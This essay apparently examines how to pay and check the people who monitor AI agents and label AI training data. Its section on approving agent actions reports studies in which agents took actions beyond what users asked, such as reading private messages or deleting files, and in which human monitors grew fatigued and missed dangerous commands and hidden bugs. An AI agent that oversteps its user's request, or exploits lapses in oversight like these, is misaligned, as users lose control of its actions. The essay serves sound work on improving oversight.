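On rewarded displays that contained a vertical bar, people answered faster (0.84 seconds instead of 0.88) and missed fewer bars. But when there was no vertical bar, they took slightly longer to say so and raised more false alarms. Kang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the reward shifted people's threshold toward "yes", which is surprising because a correct "no" earned just as much. The bonus was harder to earn on displays without a vertical bar, because it takes longer to be sure that one is absent, but the pattern held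 when the researchers set separate time limits for the two answers. So even a bonus that treats both answers equally may produce extra false alarms.

Kang and colleagues cite experiments in which money also improved sensitivity when a cue showed people where to look. In the planet-hunting experiment, though, paying for each mark increased false alarms but not real finds.

### When harm is rare

Even without a reward for speed, people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments have found miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people when at most a tenth of the images contain a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.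 The paper also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

The largest gap comes from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The harmful actions in the example above are about as rare as the items players usually missed, so a monitor might become good at catching the agent's usual mistakes and still miss a kind of harm that comes up once a year.

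*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, partly because they became less willing to report one, which also reduced false alarms. They also answered "absent" sooner and looked at fewer objects before giving up, so they probably never saw some of the targets they missed.

Rarity therefore affects monitors much as a reward for speed does, and a monitor who faces both may miss a great deal. Rarity also makes paying for alarms more defensible than the first example suggests. If monitors are already too reluctant to flag, a modest reward for real catches could bring them closer to the right threshold. Too large a reward would push them past it, and the principal can't tell from the number of flags which has happened.

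### Accuracy scores

Scoring monitors on accuracy seems better than counting their flags or measuring their speed. Companies do this with content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. *The Trauma Floor* (2019), by Casey Newton of The Verge, described moderators in Phoenix who reviewed Facebook posts for a contractor and risked losing their jobs if their accuracy score fell below 95%. Auditors determined the score by re-examining a sample of each moderator's decisions.

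Like GlobalLogic's moderators with their 97% target, these moderators had a reason to agree with whoever checked them. If a team learns that its auditor tends to read veiled threats as jokes and starts doing the same, the platform will keep more threats online while its own figures show the moderators improving. Newton's interviews show that moderators worried about their scores, but not how often they changed a decision to protect them.

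When harm is rare, an overall accuracy score can also rank a monitor who reads nothing above a careful one, even if the auditor is always right. In the example with ten harmful actions in 10,000, the careful monitor makes one miss and 100 false alarms, and scores 99.0%. Someone who approves everything without reading it makes ten misses and no false alarms, and scores 99.9%. Both meet a 97% target.

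Content moderation is less vulnerable to this, because users have reported many of the posts that moderators see, and more of them break the rules. For monitors of AI agents, the principal would have to score harmful and harmless actions separately. A random sample of 50 decisions a week would not be enough, since it would include a harmful action only about once in 20 weeks.

### Crying wolf

Banks have monitored their customers on governments' behalf for decades. When an American bank thinks a payment may be money laundering, it files a suspicious activity report. The authorities can fine the bank for failing to report a payment that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer. One bank's report wrongly implicated Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

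*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how heavy fines can make these reports useless. The bank first decides whether to examine a payment, which costs it something. If it does, it may see a warning sign, which can be wrong. It then decides whether to file a report, at a cost *c*. The authorities see only whether there is a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. They investigate reported payments more thoroughly than others. If they prove that an unreported payment was laundering, they fine the bank *F*.

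A bank that has examined a payment and seen no warning sign will still report it if

q × I × F > c

where *q* is the chance that such a payment is laundering and *I* is the chance that the authorities would discover this without a report. Suppose 1% of payments are laundering and the warning sign is right 90% of the time, for both kinds of payment. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% with a warning sign and 0.11% without one. If the authorities discover 10% of unreported cases and a report costs $100, the bank will report every payment once the fine exceeds about $892,000. A reported payment is then no more likely to be laundering than any other payment.

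The fine can also be too low. If examining a payment costs $5, the bank won't examine any unless the fine is above about $17,600. Between the two limits, the bank examines every payment and reports only those with warning signs. Takáts shows that as fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. When the bank reports everything, the authorities catch no more launderers than if it had examined nothing, but society still pays for the paperwork.

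Takáts's most obvious remedy is to reduce the fines, or to exempt banks with a good reporting record from them for a period. Another is to charge banks a fee for each report, since each extra report makes the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Without a fee, there may be no fine that works. For example, if a report cost the bank 50 cents instead of $100, a fine above about $4,500 would give it reason to report everything, but selective monitoring would not be worthwhile until the fine reached about $5,600.

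This is a warning for developers who let monitors flag with one click and fire them for misses but never for false alarms. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The authorities will investigate more as the harm grows, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught. If the fine stayed the same, the bank might report everything. A developer that investigates missed incidents more thoroughly as its agents become more dangerous may likewise need to reduce the penalty for each miss.

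The American figures fit the model. According to Takáts, fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year from 1997 to 2000, and about 45,000 more each year from 2001 to 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, complained in 2005 that institutions were increasingly filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

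These trends don't prove that the reports caused the decline. Prosecutors may have turned to other crimes after the attacks of September 2001, and estimates of how much laundering took place are very rough. Evidence from Italy also suggests that more pressure can increase the number of useful reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared reporting before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Perhaps Italian banks were not yet under enough pressure to report everything.

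### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a file, so their users act as monitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

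Anthropic was promoting an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. The drop during sessions looks like fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the hastier ones. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect monitor in the earlier example would approve 99.9%.

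Automated checkers have thresholds too. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker's first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage that reviewed the blocked actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases. Still, the engineers could measure the trade-off between false alarms and misses and choose a threshold, whereas a human monitor's threshold may shift during the day without anyone noticing.

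Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) paid 113 people without a software background a flat $10 to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to review every action approved 96 of 238 excessive actions (40%). Another group first set general rules and so saw only about 11 prompts, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the second group's rules determined which actions they saw.

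Some of these approvals were probably sensible. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. Excluding that call, the first group's approval rate falls to 32%. The remaining approvals included letting the agent read private messages or delete an old work timesheet.

Better information seems to help more reliably than fewer prompts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny requests, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24% with a display that included the user's original instructions and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps. Their refusals of safe requests also rose, from 8% to 14%. By the formula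 above, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the volunteers became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones as well as more suspicious.

But the median decision took 33 seconds with the fuller display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. Monitors paid 10 cents per decision would earn about $11 an hour with the fuller display and $22 with the ordinary prompt, so they would have good reason to skip the information that makes them useful.

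Time also mattered in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced bugs. When a bug passed the automatic checks, people fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In 79% of the failures, they were confident that their solution met the requirements, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have revealed most of these failures.

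People caught 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden bug. The second figure comes from just six people. If larger groups show the same pattern, an agent that usually works well will quickly make its monitors less alert.

Many users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Users can allow this and still monitor the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong.

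### The missing experiment on pay

None of these studies of AI agents varied how the monitors were paid. Hossain's volunteers earned nothing, Yan's participants all earned the same, and Anthropic reported no differences in its testers' pay. The case against paying monitors per flag or per action therefore rests on signal detection theory, experiments with simple images, and research on workers looking for planets.

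The closest evidence comes from people who checked AI answers rather than actions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with a bonus for accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% where the AI was wrong, so on the remaining answers it must have risen by less than 1.6 points or fallen. The bonus may have made raters more suspicious without making them much better judges, but extra effort on the hard cases would produce a similar pattern.

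An experiment on pay would need about 60 harmful actions per group to distinguish reliably between monitors who catch 90% of them and monitors who catch 70%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, each group would have to review 60,000 actions. Planting actions that the researchers already know are harmful would be much quicker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes doing this in ordinary work, so that a monitor who misses a planted action can be given a break or retraining.

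Planted cases can also make people more alert. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only occasional bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering such test cases through the work seems to help just as much, and that people then search longer before deciding nothing is there. But those people were looking for a single, well-defined target. A principal can plant only the kinds of harm it has already imagined, and monitors may learn to look for those.

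## Can checks on a sample of the work keep collectors honest?

Planted cases can test labelers as well as monitors. For labelers, these are usually gold questions, which are items with known answers that the principal mixes in unannounced. The principal can also audit finished work by re-examining a random sample and rewarding or penalizing the collector based on the results. Both methods check only a small share of the items but are meant to give the collector a reason to take care over all of them.

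### How large the penalty must be

Taking care pays for a labeler when

a × d × P ≥ g

where *a* is the share of items the principal checks, *d* is the extra chance that a check finds an error if the labeler rushed, *P* is the penalty for each error it finds, and *g* is what the labeler gains by rushing one item.

The labeler in the earlier example earned $0.50 per item and could either spend four minutes on each item and be right 90% of the time, or spend one minute and be right 70% of the time. Suppose the company now assigns a fixed number of items, so that rushing earns free time instead of more pay, and the labeler values free time at $7.50 an hour. Rushing then saves three minutes per item, worth $0.375, but raises the chance of a wrong answer by 20 percentage points. If the company checks 5% of items, the penalty for a wrong answer must be at least 0.375 / (0.05 × 0.20) to deter rushing.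 That comes to $37.50, or 75 times the pay for the item.

Careful labelers would pay such penalties too, because they get 10% of items wrong. The penalties would cost them an average of 0.05 × 0.10 × $37.50, or about $0.19, out of each $0.50 payment. Four minutes of their time is worth $0.50, so the company would have to raise its rate to about $0.69 to keep them.

Checking only clear-cut items makes the penalty much cheaper for careful labelers. Suppose they miss 1% of these items and hasty labelers miss 21%. The difference is still 20 points, so the penalty stays at $37.50, but it now costs a careful labeler only about $0.02 per item. If the items were so obvious that hasty labelers missed only 5% of them, however, the penalty would have to be $187.50. The best items are easy for labelers who read both answers to the end but hard for those who skim, such as a pair in which a polished answer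 has a wrong sum in its last line.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general version of this condition. In their scheme, a collector gets a flat payment for each unchecked item and a reward for matching a trusted evaluator on each checked one. Taking care is a collector's best choice, whatever other collectors do, once the checking rate exceeds the cost of effort divided by the extra reward a careful report earns over the best report possible without effort. They add that a peer-grading system of this kind ran effectively for three years in a large class.

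The comparison with the best effortless report matters because labelers will look for the best shortcut. Suppose a chatbot is right 88% of the time and asking it takes a minute. A check on its answer is then only two percentage points more likely to find an error than a check on careful work, and the penalty would have to be $375 to deter the shortcut. A principal who only wants accurate labels may not mind losing so little accuracy, but one who is paying for a human opinion should mind the use of a chatbot, and accuracy checks will do little to prevent it.

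### Fines that workers can't pay

In the formula, only the product of the checking rate and the penalty matters, so by the formula alone a company could check one item in a million and set a huge fine. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that extra checking would have no value if workers cared only about their average pay and the company could pay or fine them any amount. But people dislike risk, and a gig worker who owes the company thousands of dollars will probably disappear without paying.

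The company could instead pay $37.50 for each answer it checks and finds correct. That would give labelers the same incentive, but a careful labeler would earn an average of $1.69 per item, more than three times the original rate.

Pooling the checks is cheaper. A careful labeler takes about 27 hours, roughly a week's work, to label 400 items. Suppose the company checks 20 of them, all with clear-cut answers, and pays $33 for the week plus a $170 bonus if no more than one of the 20 is wrong. A careful labeler earns the bonus in 98% of weeks and averages $200 a week, the same as at $0.50 per item. Someone who rushes everything earns it in only 6% of weeks, so they save $150 worth of time but lose about $157 in pay on average. That leaves them slightly worse off than if they had taken care, and no labeler ever owes the company money.

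But a careful labeler will still miss the bonus about once in 59 weeks, and that week will earn $33 for 27 hours of good work. If the company instead checked ordinary items, of which careful labelers get 10% wrong, a careful labeler would miss the bonus in 13% of weeks even if the company allowed three errors in 20.

### Easing off

Even with the $170 bonus, a careful labeler is so likely to pass the check that they could rush about 3% of the items and come out slightly ahead.

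*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this behavior with a principal-agent model of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom used. The company announces how it will pay, and the labeler then chooses how careful to be, which the company can't see. The company checks *n* items, estimates the labeler's care from them, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The researchers compare the company's result with what it could achieve if it saw the labeler's care directly.

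Labelers adjust how much care they take in response to the test. If they didn't, the chance that a good labeler would fail by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the company checked more items. But once that chance is small, labelers no longer need to be as careful to pass, so they ease off until failing becomes a real risk again. The company's shortfall therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of items checked. Going from 100 checks to 400 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.3.

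Liu, Wang and colleagues prove the same for checks that an item either passes or fails. They also prove that if pay depends on the share of checks the labeler passes, the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many checks reduce it to a quarter. No other form of payment shrinks it at a faster rate. These results apply as the number of checks becomes large, so they don't give the size of the shortfall with only 20.

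The same week of work shows why gradual pay helps. Suppose the company starts from $209 and deducts $43 for each wrong answer among the 20 checks, down to zero. Careful labelers still average about $200. About one week in six, they lose $43 for a single mistake, which is easier to bear than losing $170. They also have no reason to rush even a few items, because each rushed item lowers their expected pay by slightly more than the time saved is worth.

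All this assumes that labelers work out what they can get away with, which only some people do. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company monitored employees at a telephone call center. A significant fraction behaved as "rational cheaters", who shirk when they expect to benefit, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the changes in monitoring. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, those whose attitude toward the company was below the median logged 79% more bad calls. Unfair treatment may lead people to cheat, but people who cheat may also think badly of their employer to justify it. If fair treatment does reduce cheating, a company that penalizes careful people for bad luck could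 lose more than it gains.

### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, since a wrong answer to a 50–50 question doesn't show whether the person took care. The question should also resemble the ordinary ones, so that people treat both the same way.

To find such questions with little effort, they use a reward model to pick out the pairs of answers where its prediction of which one people prefer is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time. They suggest that experts then review the candidates.

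The researchers tested the questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, who judged which of two AI responses was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, including two checks, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both checks right. For half the participants, the checks were real gold questions. For the others, the researchers added an instruction, such as to select Response 1, to the same two pairs. Surveys often use instructions like this to catch people who aren't reading.

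| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed both checks | Accuracy, people who failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Real gold questions separated good labelers from poor ones better than checks of whether someone noticed an instruction, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. This is unsurprising, since the gold questions resemble the work itself. With only 45 people in each group, though, the difference could be chance. The researchers also suggest that real gold questions influence behavior more, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it had no group without checks. The gap between people who passed and people who failed measures how well a check sorts labelers, not how much care it produces.

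Gold questions chosen with a reward model may also fail to catch labelers who take shortcuts. If the model has learned to score long answers higher, the longer answer may win easily in some of the pairs it rates with the most confidence, and a labeler who always picks the longer answer would pass those checks. Someone who pastes each pair into a chatbot would probably pass too, because these questions are the easiest for AI. Experts who review the candidate questions could add pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, or in which chatbots tend to choose wrongly.

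### When workers recognize the checks

Gold questions are expensive to write, so companies reuse them, which makes them recognizable. Suppose three people label each ordinary item, but every labeler gets the same 20 gold questions. If ten labelers compare their lists, any item on four or more lists must be a gold question. They can then answer those 20 carefully and rush the rest. The company will see excellent scores, but its checks will no longer deter rushing.

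Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that helps workers spot the gold questions used to check their work. Workers pool what they have seen through a browser plug-in and a server. The system exploits the limited number of gold questions, and it still worked when the researchers randomized the questions or had a program generate them. But when they tested it with data from a real crowd-work platform, workers spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. People may behave better in a study than they would in a private chat group when they need the money, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who can cheat will.

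Companies can also benefit from gold questions they don't hide. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested openly marked gold questions on tasks such as finding objects in images. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality significantly better than doing only one, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. People can learn what the company wants from feedback on a marked question, but they can learn this from a hidden question only if the company later reveals the answer.

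Audits of finished work are harder to evade, because the company can choose the sample after the labeler has submitted everything, so labelers can't warn each other which items will be checked. But somebody has to judge each sampled item afresh, whereas the company can reuse a gold question on thousands of people.

### When careful people disagree

An audit of preference labels can punish people for honest dissent. Suppose that 75% of careful people, experts included, would prefer answer A. A careful labeler will then agree with an expert 62.5% of the time, and someone who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. With 5% of items checked and the same $0.375 gain from rushing, the penalty for disagreeing would have to be $60 to deter coin-flipping. That penalty would cost careful labelers an average of $1.13 per item, more than twice what they earn. They would do much better by predicting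 the expert's choice and giving that instead of their own.

It is also hard to tell from such an audit which labelers are careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many items per labeler a company would have to check, even if it knew what share of people preferred each answer. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the company would need to check roughly 100 to 500 items to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If each labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would be re-examining a large part of the work. It could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to check them.

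Like Ghafouri and colleagues, the researchers propose repeating some of each labeler's items, which they call self-consistency monitoring. They assume that a labeler judges a share *η* of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest, and that careful judgments also change now and then, at a rate that depends on *δ*. The chance that the two labels match is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If *δ* is 0.02, a fully careful labeler gives the same answer on 99% of repeated items, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of items does so on 89%. The company needs about 60 repeated items to tell the two apart with less than a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. If it instead measured how often they agreed with an expert on the 75–25 pairs, the careful labeler would agree 62.5% of the time and the other 60%, and the company would need about 4,000 items.

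Repeating items doesn't penalize honest dissenters, since they only have to agree with themselves, and it needs no expert. But it misses raters who always pick the longer answer, and anyone who recognizes a repeated item and remembers what they clicked. The model leaves out both possibilities because its careless labelers choose at random. Once repetition affects pay, labelers have a reason to adopt a simple rule and stick to it, so a company should combine repeated items with gold questions that such rules get wrong.

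Another option is to compare labelers with one another. But *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) found in simulations that this is a weak substitute for checks when labelers make little effort, because the answers used for comparison are then unreliable too.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the cases so far, the checker has been trustworthy. The best evidence on what happens when the auditor has a conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analyzing the required samples, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

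Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 factories. In about half of them, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the rate but not which factories the staff would visit.
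- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers secretly had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of these factories too, so they could compare auditors' reports under each system with independent measurements.

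Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. They reported 73% in a narrow band just below the limit, presumably because a reading there avoids trouble without looking implausibly low. In the repeat readings, only 19% of factories fell in that band and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

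The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors joining the program. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect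 fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because the trial introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, after falling through the previous year, so the bonuses probably helped, though that comparison wasn't randomized. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing auditors business, so checks alone would be a weak deterrent.

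### Who pays the auditor, and who checks them?

The trial gives good reason not to let people choose and pay their own reviewers. AI data companies often hire the reviewers who check their contractors' work, then sell the data to developers. These companies have more reason than a factory to want honest checks, since a developer that gets bad data may switch suppliers. But they also want each batch to pass, and a developer may never trace a weakness in its model to a particular batch.

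A developer could copy most of the Gujarat system by hiring reviewers itself, assigning them to batches at random, paying them a fee that covers the time a proper review takes, and having its own staff repeat some reviews. The parallel is closest for work with a ground truth, such as checking code or citations, because two people measuring the same chimney in Gujarat with the same equipment could expect similar readings. Two careful reviewers of a preference label may disagree, and a bonus for matching the second reviewer would reward the first for guessing the second's answer.

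Reviewers can be contractors too, as on OpenAI's projects, and a quota gives them the same reason to rush as it gives labelers. Those who fall behind will tend to approve. If reviewers approve half of their items unread, a company that believes it is checking 5% of labels is checking only 2.5%, and the $37.50 penalty in the first example would have to double to $75. Paying reviewers for each error they find would instead give them a reason to reject answers that are merely unusual.

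Checking reviewers takes much less work than checking labelers. If reviewers examine 5% of a million labels and the developer's staff re-examine 5% of those reviews, the staff check 2,500 items, which takes about 167 hours at four minutes each. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a similar hierarchy for grading by students, proposed by Luca de Alfaro and others. Teachers check only the top layer of students, and everyone below is rewarded based on how the grades they give compare with those given by other students. In theory, honest grading in the top layer then makes honesty the best choice in every layer below. But the proof requires all students to know which layer they are in, and if the top layer stopped grading carefully, that would undermine honesty in the layers below.

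A random sample of reviews can make reviewers who approve everything look good, just as an accuracy score does for monitors who approve everything. The developer's staff should therefore also slip labels they know are wrong into the reviewers' queue, along with unusual but defensible ones, and count separately how many of each kind a reviewer rejects.

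## Can collectors be paid for how well their answers match those of others?

All of these checks need someone whose answers the company already trusts. For preference labels, such people are expensive and often disagree with each other. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to work without them. It scores each collector's answers by how they relate to the answers of other collectors, whom the company doesn't have to trust individually.

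### Why simple agreement rewards the obvious answer

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues describe how this fails when raters look for toxic messages and only 5% are toxic. Suppose careful raters are right 90% of the time, whether or not a message is toxic. Two careful raters then agree on 82% of messages. But someone who reads nothing and always answers "not toxic" agrees with a careful rater on 86%, so the lazy rater earns more even if everyone else is honest.

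Paying for matching answers also gives careful raters a reason to misreport what they see. Toxic messages are rare and raters make mistakes, so when one careful rater thinks a message is toxic, another will agree only 36% of the time. The first rater would expect to earn more by answering "not toxic", and the developer would lose the reports of toxic messages, which it needs most.

### Treating an answer as a forecast

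Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to make honesty pay in such cases. A rater who thinks a message is toxic should expect the next rater to agree 36% of the time, whereas a rater who thinks it is harmless should expect a "toxic" answer only 10% of the time. The payment system converts each answer into the corresponding forecast and then scores the forecast. One suitable formula is

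score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the other rater answers "toxic" and 0 if not. A rater who thinks the message is toxic can expect to score 0.77 by admitting it and 0.71 by hiding it. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by changing their own behavior while everyone else stays honest.

However, the company has to know the 36% and 10% figures in advance, and raters have to share those expectations. Raters also earn more if they all always answer "not toxic". Each then scores 0.99 per message, compared with an average of 0.89 when everyone is honest, and no rater gains by answering differently from the rest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium under this method.

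### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person two questions: what they think, and what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

log (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting accurately. If 30% of raters call a reply dangerous and the average prediction was 20%, each of them earns log 1.5, or 0.41. The other 70% earn log (0.70/0.80), or −0.13, although they are the majority.

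The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds a reply dangerous will usually predict that more people find it dangerous than someone who finds it harmless would. Each person should therefore expect their own view to be more common than the whole group predicts, even if they know they are in the minority.

The proof assumes that people start from the same beliefs and revise them correctly. It also needs very many people to answer each question, which a company paying for every label can't afford. A version exists for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that it pays the most when everyone gives the same answer without looking at the question.

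### Subtracting the agreement that comes free

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule needs no predictions and no advance knowledge of how answers are related. It compares two workers on an item they both labeled, and then compares their answers to two unrelated items, one from each worker:

score = agreement on the shared item − agreement on the unrelated items

Matching answers count as 1 and different answers as 0. If two workers agree because they both looked at the same item, their answers will match more often on shared items than on unrelated ones. If they agree because they always give the same answer, their answers will match just as often on unrelated items.

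The table shows average scores when the two possible answers, A and B, are equally likely to be correct.

| Worker | Compared with | Agreement on shared items | Agreement on unrelated items | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful (90% right) | Careful worker | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Hasty (70% right) | Careful worker | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Always answers A | Someone who always answers A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
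| Copies an AI model (70% right) | Careful worker | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Copies an AI model (70% right) | Someone who copies the same model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working at full effort and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, even if nobody can observe which. Each worker must label several similar items without knowing whose answers the company will use for comparison. The proof also assumes that a worker who makes no effort can be no more accurate than a coin flip.

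The rule can be expensive. In the earlier example, a labeler who rushed saved time worth $0.375 per item. If the other workers are careful, rushing lowers a labeler's score by 0.16 points, so each point has to be worth at least $2.34 to deter it. Careful labelers would then average about $0.75 per item instead of $0.50. The reward for care is weaker if the other workers are hasty, because taking care then gains only 0.08 points, and each point has to be worth $4.69.

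A single item can also score −1, which would leave the labeler owing money. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest preventing this by adding a point to every payment, but at $2.34 a point that would raise average pay to about $3.09 per item. Paying for the week's total score is much cheaper, because a careful labeler's total for several hundred items will almost never be negative.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for AI data. Two people who copy the same mediocre model earn 0.50 each, over 50% more than two careful workers. Someone who copies while everyone else works honestly earns only 0.16. But copying earns more than honest work once about a third of the other workers do it, even ignoring the time it saves, and in recent studies of Mechanical Turk, more than a third of workers were suspected of using AI.

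### More than two answers

The same rule can encourage exaggeration when answers form a scale. Suppose raters choose between "A much better", "A slightly better" and "B better", and use these answers 27.5%, 27.5% and 45% of the time. Two honest raters give the same answer on 70% of pairs. On another 20%, both prefer A but differ on how much. Their average score is 0.35. If they agreed to answer "A much better" whenever they preferred A, their average score would rise to 0.40.

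Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fix this with a rule they call correlated agreement. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, the company calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

where P(i, j) is how often two people give those answers to the same item, and P(i)P(j) is how often this would happen by chance. If the difference is positive, the two answers count as a match. In the example, "much better" and "slightly better" count as a match, so honest raters also score 0.40 and gain nothing by exaggerating.

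Raters lose nothing by exaggerating a preference when the payment rule treats the mild and strong answers as interchangeable. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honest reporting is strictly better than the alternatives if no two answers count as matching exactly the same set of answers. When that condition fails, raters still have a reason to look at the item but may have no reason to report fine distinctions. This matters less to developers who discard preference strength before training.

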